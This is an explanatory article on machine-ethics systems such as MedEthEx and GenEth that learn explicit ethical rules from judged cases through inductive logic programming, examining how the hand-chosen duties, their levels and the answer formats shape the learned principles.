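# Hand-chosen moral features in systems that learn ethical rules from cases

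## How these systems learn an ethical rule from judged cases

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make autonomous systems act ethically. Most researchers in the field either write an ethical theory or a set of rules into a program and have it apply them to each situation, or have a learning algorithm find the pattern in examples of moral judgments. A few systems combine these approaches. People choose a short list of moral duties and judge a handful of cases, and a learning algorithm then produces an explicit rule for what to do when the duties conflict. The best known of these systems is GenEth, by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut.

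### The complaint against learned morality

When a system learns morality from examples, nobody has to write down a complete ethics in advance, and the system will give an answer in situations its makers never thought of. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, acknowledge these advantages but warn that purely learned ethics can be dangerous because its conclusions are so hard to explain and justify. This problem is worst with neural networks, which store what they have learned as many numerical weights. An observer can see that a network classifies an action as wrong but cannot read the reason from its weights.

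Delphi, the example most people in the field cite, is a neural network that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2021 on a large body of ordinary people's moral judgments. It gives a verdict on almost any everyday situation that a user types in. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human judges, but users soon found that rewording a question could change the verdict and that some answers were inconsistent or offensive. Zhong and colleagues also report an objection from Talat and colleagues, who argue that a record of people's moral judgments does not settle what anyone ought to do, and that a machine that issues moral verdicts based on such a record discourages people from arguing about them.

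There are two separate complaints about learned morality. One is that it is opaque, so nobody can tell why the system reached its verdict. The other is that it is unprincipled. Even a clear summary of what some crowd happened to think would offer no principle to appeal to for someone who disputes the verdict. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) object to the opacity, arguing that even verified good behaviour does not justify trust in an autonomous system unless the system can also state the causes of its decisions.

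The Andersons had an answer to both complaints well before Delphi existed. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), they argue that explicit ethical principles should guide the behaviour of autonomous systems, and that those principles should come from a consensus of ethicists. An explicit principle deals with the opacity, since the system can show which part of the principle decided the matter and which judged cases lie behind that part. The consensus is meant to deal with the lack of principle. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They think agreement is likely in the areas where people will actually deploy such machines, because people will find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat each other. This last point is a conjecture, and much of their argument depends on it.

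### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

Before working with several duties, the Andersons wrote Jeremy, a program that implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. On this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. Users estimated how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person and how likely that was, and the program multiplied these estimates and added up the results for each action. The arithmetic was easy, but *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that they moved on because most ethicists think the theory gives wrong answers. For instance, it can approve of killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

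They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that no single principle captures morality. People have several prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand, so that a promise binds, but not if keeping it means leaving someone to drown. As Anderson and colleagues report it, Ross's list has seven entries, and he allowed that others might revise it:

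- fidelity, or keeping promises and agreements;
- reparation, or making amends for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude, or returning favours;
- justice, or treating people as they deserve;
- beneficence, or bringing about the most good;
- nonmaleficence, or causing the least harm;
- self-improvement, or developing one's own abilities.

Ross deliberately separated beneficence, the duty to help, from nonmaleficence, the duty not to harm. If the duty not to harm is stronger, his theory can explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save five, which a theory that adds all goods and harms into a single sum cannot do.

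Ross's theory has no procedure for settling conflicts between duties, and he advises using intuition to decide which duty is stronger in the circumstances. Anderson and colleagues regard the lack of a procedure as a serious gap. They want a theory that never classes the same action as both right and wrong, gives an answer in every dilemma, can be followed in practice and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Without a procedure for conflicts, Ross's list can fail all four requirements. It can fail the last because anyone can rationalise a bad choice by declaring that the duty supporting it was stronger.

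They propose extracting the procedure from cases. Ethicists may be confident about what to do for a particular patient even if they can't state a general rule for weighing harm against autonomy. Given enough of these judgments, a program can look for a rule that fits them. Ethicists can then test the rule on further cases and revise it where it goes wrong. The approach is modeled on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the method of repeatedly adjusting general principles and particular judgments in light of each other.

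### Inductive logic programming

These systems find the rule with inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The user supplies positive examples, in which some relation holds, and negative examples, in which it does not. The algorithm searches for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In these systems the relation is supersedes(Action1, Action2), which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second.

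Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming (ILP) over a simpler technique because nobody knew beforehand how the duties relate to one another, including whether they form an order or whether their priorities are transitive. They thought a fixed weight for each duty was too crude to express the possibilities. Rules also allow an automatic check for consistency. Dyoub and colleagues add that ILP can work from very few examples, which suits ethics because cases with an agreed answer are scarce.

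### From MedEthEx to the eldercare robot

MedEthEx, described in the 2006 paper by the Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen, was the first of these systems to draw much notice. It advises health-care workers whose patients refuse treatment. A second program, EthEl, applied the approach to eldercare, where its main task was to remind a patient to take her medication.

GenEth, from 2014, is a more general tool with no duties built in. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, names the features that matter in them and states which action is preferable, and the program revises its rule after each entry. A feature is a property of an action that the system treats as morally relevant, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and each feature creates one duty, either to increase it or to reduce it. The Andersons' demonstrations of the tool included the question of when a car should take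 control from its driver. A journal version, *GenEth* (2018), followed. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied a principle of this kind to an eldercare robot, both simulated and physical. The robot is a big step from MedEthEx, which only gives advice and leaves the decision to a person.

Few systems learn ethical rules this way. Zhong and colleagues call ILP the most prominent approach among hybrids of rules and learning, but list only three works under it: MedEthEx, a 2019 system by Dyoub and colleagues, and a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, including both Andersons, that drew its judgments from the public instead of from ethicists. Much of the newer work uses other methods. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) survey systems that learn from rewards and punishments, which reviews of the period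 before 2020 tended to leave out. Zhong and colleagues still recommend more research on hybrids, to combine the transparency of rules with the flexibility of learning. They also find no standard way of measuring how well any machine-ethics system judges, so published work does not establish whether learned rules do better or worse than neural networks.

MedEthEx shows most clearly how the learning works, because its training set has only four cases and a reader can redo the learning by hand.

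### Four patients who refuse treatment

The dilemma is common in medicine. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Anderson and colleagues took the duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which adds respect for autonomy to Ross's duties of beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. They left justice out of this dilemma, so three duties remain. Each action gets a level on each duty, a whole number (here from -2 to +2) that measures how far the action violates or satisfies that duty.

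On nonmaleficence, -2 means the action will probably cause the patient severe and preventable harm, +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm, and 0 means it is unlikely to do either. On beneficence, +2 means the action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and -2 means the other action would have done so. Respect for autonomy has only three usable levels. Trying again counts as -1, while accepting a refusal counts as +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient has sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

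The training cases are as follows.

- *The antibiotic.* A patient refuses, out of long-standing religious belief, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The worker should accept.
- *The virus.* A patient refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms of a virus that must run its course. He has heard false rumours that the medicine is unsafe. The worker should accept, because so little good is at stake.
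- *The chemotherapy.* A patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. Against clear evidence, he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
- *The facial growth.* A patient refuses simple and safe surgery to remove a large noncancerous growth that has damaged his career and social life. He has resigned himself to being an outcast, and his doctor thinks that depression lies behind the refusal. The worker should try again.

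These verdicts come from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project ethicist, that is, the ethicist on the development team, whose views Anderson and colleagues describe as reflecting a general consensus. The consensus behind this first rule is therefore a narrow one, at least as documented. The levels they gave to the eight actions are these:

| Case | Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
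|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Antibiotic | **Accept (preferable)** | -2 | -2 | +2 |
| | Try again | +2 | +2 | -1 |
| Virus | **Accept (preferable)** | 0 | -1 | +1 |
| | Try again | 0 | +1 | -1 |
| Chemotherapy | **Try again (preferable)** | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| | Accept | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| Facial growth | **Try again (preferable)** | 0 | +2 | -1 |
| | Accept | 0 | -2 | +1 |

Each row of numbers is a duty vector, a list of levels that represents an action. For each duty, the system subtracts one action's level from the other's to get a differential. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores -2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2, so the differential is -4. The differential is also -4 for beneficence, and it is 2 - (-1) = 3 for autonomy. The system represents the case as (-4, -4, 3). A positive number means that the preferable action does better on that duty than the alternative, and a negative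 number means that it does worse.

The negative examples require no further moral judgment. If accepting is preferable to trying again, then trying again is not preferable to accepting, so the same case with its actions swapped, and therefore every sign reversed, serves as a negative example.

| Case | Positive example | Negative example (actions swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (-4, -4, 3) | (4, 4, -3) |
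| Virus | (0, -2, 2) | (0, 2, -2) |
| Chemotherapy | (2, 2, -2) | (-2, -2, 2) |
| Facial growth | (0, 4, -2) | (0, -4, 2) |

### How the search finds the clauses

The algorithm has to separate the middle column from the right-hand one, which it does with clauses. A clause sets a minimum for each of the three differentials and covers only cases that meet all three. Anderson and Anderson describe the search step by step for GenEth, and the clauses of MedEthEx fit the same description. The search starts with every minimum at the lowest possible value, here -4, so the clause covers every case, including the negative examples. It then raises the minimums until the clause covers no negative examples. If the clause no longer covers some positive examples, the search starts again with a new clause for them.

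The antibiotic case is already at the minimum of -4 on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, so raising either minimum would exclude it. Only the autonomy minimum can be raised. The case has an autonomy differential of 3, and no negative example has more than 2, so requiring at least 3 excludes all four negative examples. It also excludes the other three positive examples, which need clauses of their own.

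The clause for the virus case ends up with all three of its minimums raised. An autonomy minimum of -1 excludes two negative examples, the swapped antibiotic and virus cases. The other two, the swapped chemotherapy and facial growth cases, have the same autonomy differential as the virus case, 2, so no autonomy minimum can exclude them without also excluding it. The swapped chemotherapy case is worse than the virus case on nonmaleficence (-2 against 0), so a nonmaleficence minimum of -1 excludes it. The swapped growth case differs from the virus case only on beneficence (-4 against -2), so a beneficence minimum of -3 excludes it.

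For the chemotherapy case, a nonmaleficence minimum of 1 excludes every negative example except the swapped antibiotic case, and an autonomy minimum of -2 excludes that. The growth case goes the same way, with a beneficence minimum of 3 doing the main work. The complete result, with the dash marking a minimum still at -4 and therefore without effect, is:

| Clause found for | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | What it amounts to in this dilemma |
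|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Antibiotic | – | – | 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal, whatever the harm or lost benefit |
| Virus | -1 | -3 | -1 | Accept a less than fully autonomous refusal if no harm and at most a modest benefit is at stake |
| Chemotherapy | 1 | – | -2 | Try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and any harm is at stake |
| Facial growth | – | 3 | -2 | Try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and a large benefit is at stake |

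The first action is preferable if any one clause is met. Anderson and colleagues condense the four clauses into the learned principle, the rule that the system outputs: a health-care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

Each raised minimum in the table is exactly one step above the value of a negative example that it has to exclude. The autonomy minimum is 3 because two negative examples reach 2, and the beneficence minimum is 3 because the swapped virus case reaches 2. The positive examples determine what a clause must cover, and the clause then extends as far as it can without covering a negative example.

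### How far four cases carry

The dilemma has 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), because the potential harm is none, some or severe, the potential benefit also has three grades, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The system was trained on four of these cases, and the principle it learned also determines the answer in the other 14.

This can be checked by counting the cases. Nine of the 18 involve a fully autonomous refusal, and the antibiotic clause favours accepting the refusal in all of them. Six of the other nine put some harm at stake, and the chemotherapy clause favours trying again in those. Of the three cases without harm, the facial growth case has a large benefit at stake, and the virus clause covers the other two.

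Some of this reach is close to common sense. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will die of it, the worker should also accept one when less is at stake. But under the principle, the worker should also try again when harm is at stake without any loss of benefit, a combination that none of the four training cases contains. This is because no negative example required a condition on beneficence in the chemotherapy clause. Anderson and colleagues call part of the space that their clauses cover "somewhat speculative" and treat it as provisional. If an ethicist produces a case that the principle gets wrong, the training module modifies the clause.

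They also take the result as support for Ross's view that nonmaleficence outweighs beneficence, because any harm is enough to justify another attempt at persuasion, while a benefit has to be large. This support is modest, since ethicists supplied the verdicts, and ethicists who already share Ross's conviction would supply verdicts from which a program could recover it. The learning did add precision by turning a general conviction that harm matters more into definite thresholds for this one kind of decision.

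The clauses can also reproduce verdicts that a weighted sum of duties cannot, because harm and benefit can be absent from one clause and decisive in another. The 2006 paper contradicts Dyoub and colleagues, who describe MedEthEx as giving each duty a weight and choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum. Such a scheme would fail on the four cases. Let the nonnegative weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy be n, b and a. For accepting to win in the antibiotic case, 3a must be greater than 4(n + b). For trying again to win in the chemotherapy case, n + b must be greater than a, and so 4(n + b) must be greater than 4a. Together these require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible, so no such weights reproduce the ethicists' verdicts at these levels.

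### What the program learns and what people supply

GenEth's learned principles have the same shape as this one, with any number of duties and any number of clauses. In the notation of Anderson and Anderson, slightly simplified, an action a₁ is ethically preferable to an action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ v₁,ₙ)
or …
or (Δd₁ ≥ vₘ,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₘ,ₙ).

Here Δd₁ is the differential on the first of n duties, each line in brackets is one of m clauses, and each v is the lower bound that a clause sets for a duty. MedEthEx has n = 3 and m = 4, which gives twelve lower bounds. Four of them never changed from -4.

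The program learns only those lower bounds, grouped into as many clauses as the cases require. People decide that the worker has two options and that three duties bear on the choice. They also set the 24 levels in the table and say which action is preferable in each of the four cases. The learning algorithm receives vectors such as (-4, -4, 3), without the religious belief, the false rumour or the depression that the cases describe. When a health-care worker later brings MedEthEx a new patient, a person or program must turn that patient's case into numbers too before the learned principle can apply. The scorer is the person or program that assigns the levels, and the encoding is the whole step from a case in words to duty vectors, including the choice of duties and the range of the scale.

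An ethicist can read the four clauses in a minute, dispute any of them and trace each to the patient behind it, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. But the clauses refer only to levels, and a person decided that one refusal rates a +2 for autonomy and another a +1. It is therefore unclear whether such systems make learned ethical rules less opaque or move the opacity, along with much of the moral judgment, into the encoding of the cases.

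## Choosing which duties count

The encoding begins with a list of duties. If no duty on the list represents a consideration, that consideration has no number in the duty vector, so no clause can refer to it, however many cases the learner receives. The Andersons and their colleagues have used a different list for each kind of dilemma, and their reasons for choosing them vary a good deal.

### Five lists and the reasons for them

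| List | Duties |
|---|---|
| Ross | fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, nonmaleficence, self-improvement |
| Biomedical ethics | beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice, respect for autonomy |
| MedEthEx | beneficence, nonmaleficence, respect for autonomy |
| GenEth, assisted driving | prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, prevent imminent harm to persons |
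| Eldercare robot | honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy, prevent persistent immobility |

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) offered his seven duties "without claiming completeness or finality", but he denied that they were arbitrary. Each rests on a definite circumstance, such as having made a promise or wronged someone, and he thought nobody could seriously deny that such circumstances matter morally. He answered the objection that the list follows no system by saying that it records what people find when they reflect on their convictions, and that fidelity to those convictions matters more than symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five of his duties as basic, leaving out justice and self-improvement, and explains how he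 derives other duties from them. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes from gratitude for the law's benefits, an implicit promise to obey, and the good that the law does.

Anderson and colleagues give five reasons for using the biomedical list of duties and biomedical dilemmas in MedEthEx. Four duties are more manageable than seven. One member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. Health-care workers will probably have the information needed to judge whether a duty is involved and how strongly. Biomedical ethicists agree with each other more often than ethicists in other applied fields do, and the need for advice is pressing. These are sensible reasons for choosing a first project, but they don't show that promises or past wrongs are irrelevant at a bedside. Suppose the doctor of the patient with the facial growth had promised him never to raise the surgery again. Ross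 would count this as a serious reason to keep quiet. MedEthEx has no number for the promise, so the duty vectors and the advice to try again stay the same.

MedEthEx leaves out the duty of justice. One patient's refusal seldom raises a question of fair distribution, but it can when the patient refuses treatment because they cannot pay for it. Under the definition of autonomy that MedEthEx uses, a lack of funds is an external constraint, which makes the refusal less than fully autonomous. If any harm is at stake, the learned principle then requires the worker to try again to change the patient's mind, even though the patient is refusing because of the cost. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later adviser for hospitals that also uses beneficence, nonmaleficence and patient autonomy.

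The driving list has the least justification. Anderson and Anderson introduce its five features as ones that "might be" relevant, in a dilemma meant to illustrate the tool. For the eldercare robot, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) report in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* that the project ethicist used GenEth to develop the seven duties, and that these are the set needed to drive the robot's specified actions. The six actions are charging its battery, reminding the patient to take medication, engaging a patient who has not moved for some time, warning the patient that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and returning to a waiting position.

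This list follows from the robot's job. It includes maintaining readiness because a robot with a flat battery helps nobody, so the robot has to know when to charge. Anderson and Anderson hold that even a choice between a waking and a sleeping state has an ethical side. The list has no duty to protect privacy, although the robot watches for immobility and reports to a third party. A scorer could count a report as a breach of autonomy, but then a report that the patient has agreed to would carry no penalty, even if it revealed far more about her than the overseer needs to know.

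Several of these duties are not basic in Ross's sense. Readiness, interaction and movement matter largely because they are good for the patient, and staying in lane matters largely because leaving it can hurt someone. Listing them separately is convenient because sensors can detect a lane marking or a motionless patient more easily than they can detect harm. It also means that each duty counts in the learned principle independently of the reason for having it.

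Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, argue that the Andersons beg the question when they prefer Ross's theory because it allows "needed exceptions", since utilitarians dispute which exceptions are needed. They defend a form of utilitarianism on which pleasure is the only good and an action is right if it produces enough of it. They find that this theory gives the same verdict as the prima facie duties in the Andersons' own case of a robot that must decide when to override an elderly patient. One shared verdict does little to support either theory, but it shows that a theory with one morally relevant feature can fit a judgment as well as a theory with several, so ethicists can agree on a case without agreeing on the duties behind it.

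### Six cases for a car that can take over

In GenEth's driving dilemma, a driver is speeding, not staying in lane or about to hit an object, and the question is whether the car's automated control should take over. The ethicist entered six cases:

1. There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into another lane that is clear. The car should not take control.
2. The driver has been going in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead. The car should take control.
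3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital, which is set as the destination in the navigation system. The car should not take control.
4. The driver, who is alone, starts to brake for a bale of hay. A vehicle close behind will run into the car if it brakes suddenly, and the driver can't change lanes. The car should take control.
5. The driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit, with no discernible excuse. The car should take control.
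6. There is a person in front of the car. The driver can't change lanes, has not begun to brake and will soon be unable to avoid hitting the person. The car should take control.

The levels are as follows, with the preferable action in bold.

| Case | Action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | **Leave control** | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Take control | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
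| 2 | **Take control** | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Leave control | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | **Leave control** | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| | Take control | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| 4 | **Take control** | -1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 2 |
| | Leave control | -2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -2 |
| 5 | **Take control** | 0 | 0 | -1 | 2 | 0 |
| | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 1 | -2 | 0 |
| 6 | **Take control** | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |

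A positive level is always good here. For example, a positive level of "harm" means the action prevents imminent harm to persons. "Collision" seems to mean damage to vehicles, since the car that is about to hit a person scores 0 on it. Anderson and Anderson also explain it this way.

From these cases GenEth learned a principle with five clauses:

1. lane at least 1 (covers case 2);
2. collision at least 1 (covers case 4);
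3. harm at least 1 (covers cases 3, 4 and 6);
4. speed limit at least 1, and harm at least -1 (covers case 5);
5. lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm each at least -1 (covers case 1).

Anderson and Anderson say less formally that staying in one's lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. This is a reasonable summary of the six verdicts, but the levels behind it are more surprising.

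In case 5 the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit, yet both actions score 0 on harm, so the danger of driving very fast appears only as a breach of the speed limit. If the ethicist had counted the speeding as a danger to people, with 1 for taking control and -1 for leaving the driver alone, the harm differential would be 2 and clause 3 would cover the case. The learner could then have separated all six cases from their reversed versions without mentioning the speed limit. The speed limit therefore has its own clause only because both actions in case 5 were scored 0 on harm.

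The hospital case has the opposite problem. Leaving the driver in control scores 1 on preventing harm because the passenger needs a doctor, but this score excludes the risk to people the speeding car might hit. If the ethicist had decided that the two risks cancel out and entered 0 for both actions, the same verdict would have taught the system a different rule. Cases 3 and 5 would then differ only in how far the driver exceeds the limit. To fit both, the learner would have had to let any driver speed a little, even one who wasn't going to a hospital.

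### A principle that favours both actions

The six do not include a case in which a person is in the road and the car can avoid hitting them only by leaving its lane. Swerving scores -1 on lane and 1 on harm, while staying scores 1 on lane and -1 on harm. In this example, the two actions score the same on everything else.

Swerving is preferable under clause 3 because it beats staying by 2 on harm, but staying is preferable under clause 1 because it beats swerving by 2 on lane. Adding levels for the driver's autonomy would not change either result, because neither clause mentions autonomy.

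Liao and colleagues address this situation for the eldercare robot's principle, a set of clauses of the same form. When one clause favours the first action and another favours the second, neither action is ethically preferable under the principle, and either counts as a solution. In the driving case, nothing in the principle would then stop the car from staying in its lane and hitting the person. This convention meets Anderson and colleagues' requirement of consistency, but not their requirement of agreement with expert ethicists, since it is hard to imagine an ethicist who would consider the two actions equally acceptable.

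The fault comes from the list of duties and the learning algorithm together. Because staying in lane is a separate duty, the learner can account for the drifting driver in case 2 by lane alone. It also keeps every clause as general as it can. The favoured action does not do better on lane in any of the reversed examples, so a lane minimum of 1 was enough to exclude them all, and the harm minimum stayed at its lowest value. The resulting clause covers any action that keeps the car in its lane when the alternative does not, whoever gets hurt. It first appeared after case 2, before harm to persons was on the list, and no later case changed it. The later cases could hardly have done so, because the two in which the driver fails to avoid an obstacle, the hay and the person, both stipulate that the driver can't change lanes.

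A suitable case would have added a condition, as the hospital case did for the speed-limit clause. The hospital case set speed against harm, and the learner had to exclude its reversed version, so the clause includes a condition on harm.

Nor is the person in the road an isolated example. The five duties form ten pairs. For each pair, let one action do better by 2 on the first duty and worse by 2 on the second, with nothing else at stake. Checking the five clauses by hand shows that the published principle settles only four of these conflicts:

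| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| Lane against autonomy | Lane wins |
| Speed limit against autonomy | Speed limit wins |
| Harm against autonomy | Harm wins |
| Harm against speed limit | Harm wins |
| Lane against harm | Draw |
| Lane against collision | Draw |
| Lane against speed limit | Draw |
| Collision against harm | Draw |
| Collision against speed limit | Draw |
| Collision against autonomy | Draw |

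Some of the ties occur in everyday situations. With these numbers, the principle gives the car no reason to steer around a hay bale on an empty road, or to scrape a parked van to avoid hitting a child.

Anderson and Anderson say that the principle learned from six cases doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do or all the ways the listed behaviours can interact, and that more cases would probably refine it. GenEth has a help function that suggests what type of case might refine it. Their reply works for the person in the road. If an ethicist enters that case and judges swerving preferable, the reversed example satisfies clause 1, so the learner has to change that clause. It would be enough to add a requirement that the harm differential be at least -1, and then only swerving would be preferable.

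They chose general clauses deliberately, because a principle only as specific as its cases require can give provisional answers about new cases. A learner with narrow clauses would not have favoured staying in lane here, but it might not have favoured swerving either, and it would have given no answer in many other situations where the general clauses give a good one.

Still, an ethicist has to think of the missing case, and the work grows quickly as the list of duties gets longer. The eldercare robot's seven duties form 21 pairs, and real situations often involve three or four duties at once. A new case also helps only with duties already on the list, unless the ethicist adds another. The ethicist can do this when entering the case, as with the speed limit and harm to persons in the hospital case, or to resolve a contradiction between cases.

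A different list of duties would have avoided the draw without adding another case. If the ethicist had treated drifting as a danger to people, with the same levels on harm as in case 6, the differentials of case 2 would have been identical to those of case 6. The system would have learned no lane clause, and the car would swerve. However, the system could then no longer penalize drifting that endangers nobody, though it isn't obvious that it should penalize it.

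### Chatbots and features in words

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposes a customer-service chatbot that learns which answers are unethical. Its features are predicates, which are either true or false of an answer, with no levels in between. Before learning starts, the designers declare which predicates a rule may contain. The paper's example has three: the answer has no supporting evidence, it spreads a false belief, and it exploits emotions.

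The first training answer recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer labels it unethical. The program starts from the most general rule, that every answer is unethical. The trainer accepts a second answer, which has evidence behind it, so the program narrows the rule to answers without evidence. The third answer tells customers that they will become fat without the product. It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical. The trainer accepts a fourth answer, which exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. The program then adds a second rule, that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

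At this point an answer may frighten customers to any degree, provided that it has evidence and spreads no false belief. But the text around the example describes manipulating customers through fear or sadness as unethical in itself. The trainer could correct this with another example, because exploiting emotions is one of the declared predicates. However, no example could teach the program that it is wrong to insult a customer or reveal her address, because no predicate describes either act.

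A later system also depends on hand-chosen features. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that monitors a service agent's answers. One learned rule classes an answer as unethical if it uses a "sensitive slogan" irrelevant to the customer's question. When the agent praises a product as environmentally friendly, the program already has a stored fact that this phrase is a sensitive slogan. It has no information about relevance, so it treats the phrase as irrelevant by default and classes the answer as unethical. Adding the fact that the phrase is relevant removes that verdict. A human expert labels the cases that no existing rule covers, and the paper leaves the automatic choice of predicates to future work. Dyoub and colleagues had tested the prototype on only a very small set of examples.

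Rules like "unethical if it spreads a false belief" are easier to read than GenEth's. "Lane at least 1" means little to someone who has not seen the scale. But the words used to describe the cases already contain much of the moral judgment. Whether a car has left its lane is a matter of fact, whereas saying that an advertisement exploits emotions nearly condemns it. The system then only has to learn how a few such loaded descriptions combine.

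### How the answers on offer affect the verdicts

In each GenEth case, an ethicist names one of two actions as preferable. A dispute over the Moral Machine website suggests how much such a format can matter. Millions of visitors chose between pairs of unavoidable accidents to say whom a self-driving car should save. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much weight people gave to each of nine dimensions, including age, gender and social status. They found preferences for saving the young over the old and, more weakly, women over men, but visitors had no way to answer that gender should not count.

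Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people's choices change when they can choose to treat lives equally. They drew quasi-representative samples from the United States (1,174 people) and the United Kingdom (1,178) and randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that kills women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

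The third option may have been more attractive because it did not contain the word "kill", so in a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants chose a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considers who they are.

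The Moral Machine's researchers accepted that the method of measuring preferences can affect the results but disputed how much it had changed them. *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) points out that equal treatment could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Even the milder rewording in the second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The researchers also had unpublished data from a page with one slider for each dimension and equal treatment at the midpoint, where 585,531 visitors had moved at least one slider. Most of the strong preferences from the scenarios also appeared in the slider data, including those for saving more lives and younger lives. For gender and fitness, where the original preferences were weak, the midpoint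 was the most common answer. The slider data clearly contradicted the earlier choices only on social status, where people had favoured saving high-status people in the scenarios but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

The sliders could also have influenced visitors' answers, since each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. In both teams' results, most people who could ask a car to ignore gender did so. The results differ widely on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment.

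Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" is also indefinite, because it rules out considering personal characteristics but doesn't determine whom a self-driving car should hit. The car could choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course. In their study, people mainly wanted the car to disregard personal characteristics, and they found staying on course a more attractive way to do this than alternating or choosing at random.

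These experiments varied the answers offered to members of the public, not the features on an ethicist's list, so they bear on GenEth only by analogy. GenEth has an advantage over the Moral Machine because its learner can leave a listed feature out of every clause, and an ethicist who thinks gender should not count can leave it off the list. Bigman and Gray recommend much the same for cars, which can treat people equally by ignoring such features or failing to detect them. Leaving a feature out can therefore be the right moral decision. But gender is missing from the driving list and privacy from the eldercare list, and the duty vectors don't show whether either omission was deliberate. Only the designers' stated reasons could show that, and for these lists those reasons are a sentence or two long.

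## Setting how far an action satisfies or violates a duty

A duty on the list can affect a verdict only after someone assigns each action a level, a small number for how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. Anderson and colleagues combine three considerations from utilitarianism in the level: how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it reaches. They give no formula for combining them. For each duty, the ethicist who trains the system picks one of five answers, from "very satisfied" through "not involved" to "very violated". The ethicist must therefore decide unaided whether, for example, a week of severe pain violates a duty more than a year of mild pain does.

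### What the published levels mean

For patients who refuse treatment, the definitions are more specific.

| Level | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---:|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve the patient's life a lot | Accept, believing the refusal fully autonomous |
| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | Accept, believing the refusal less than fully autonomous |
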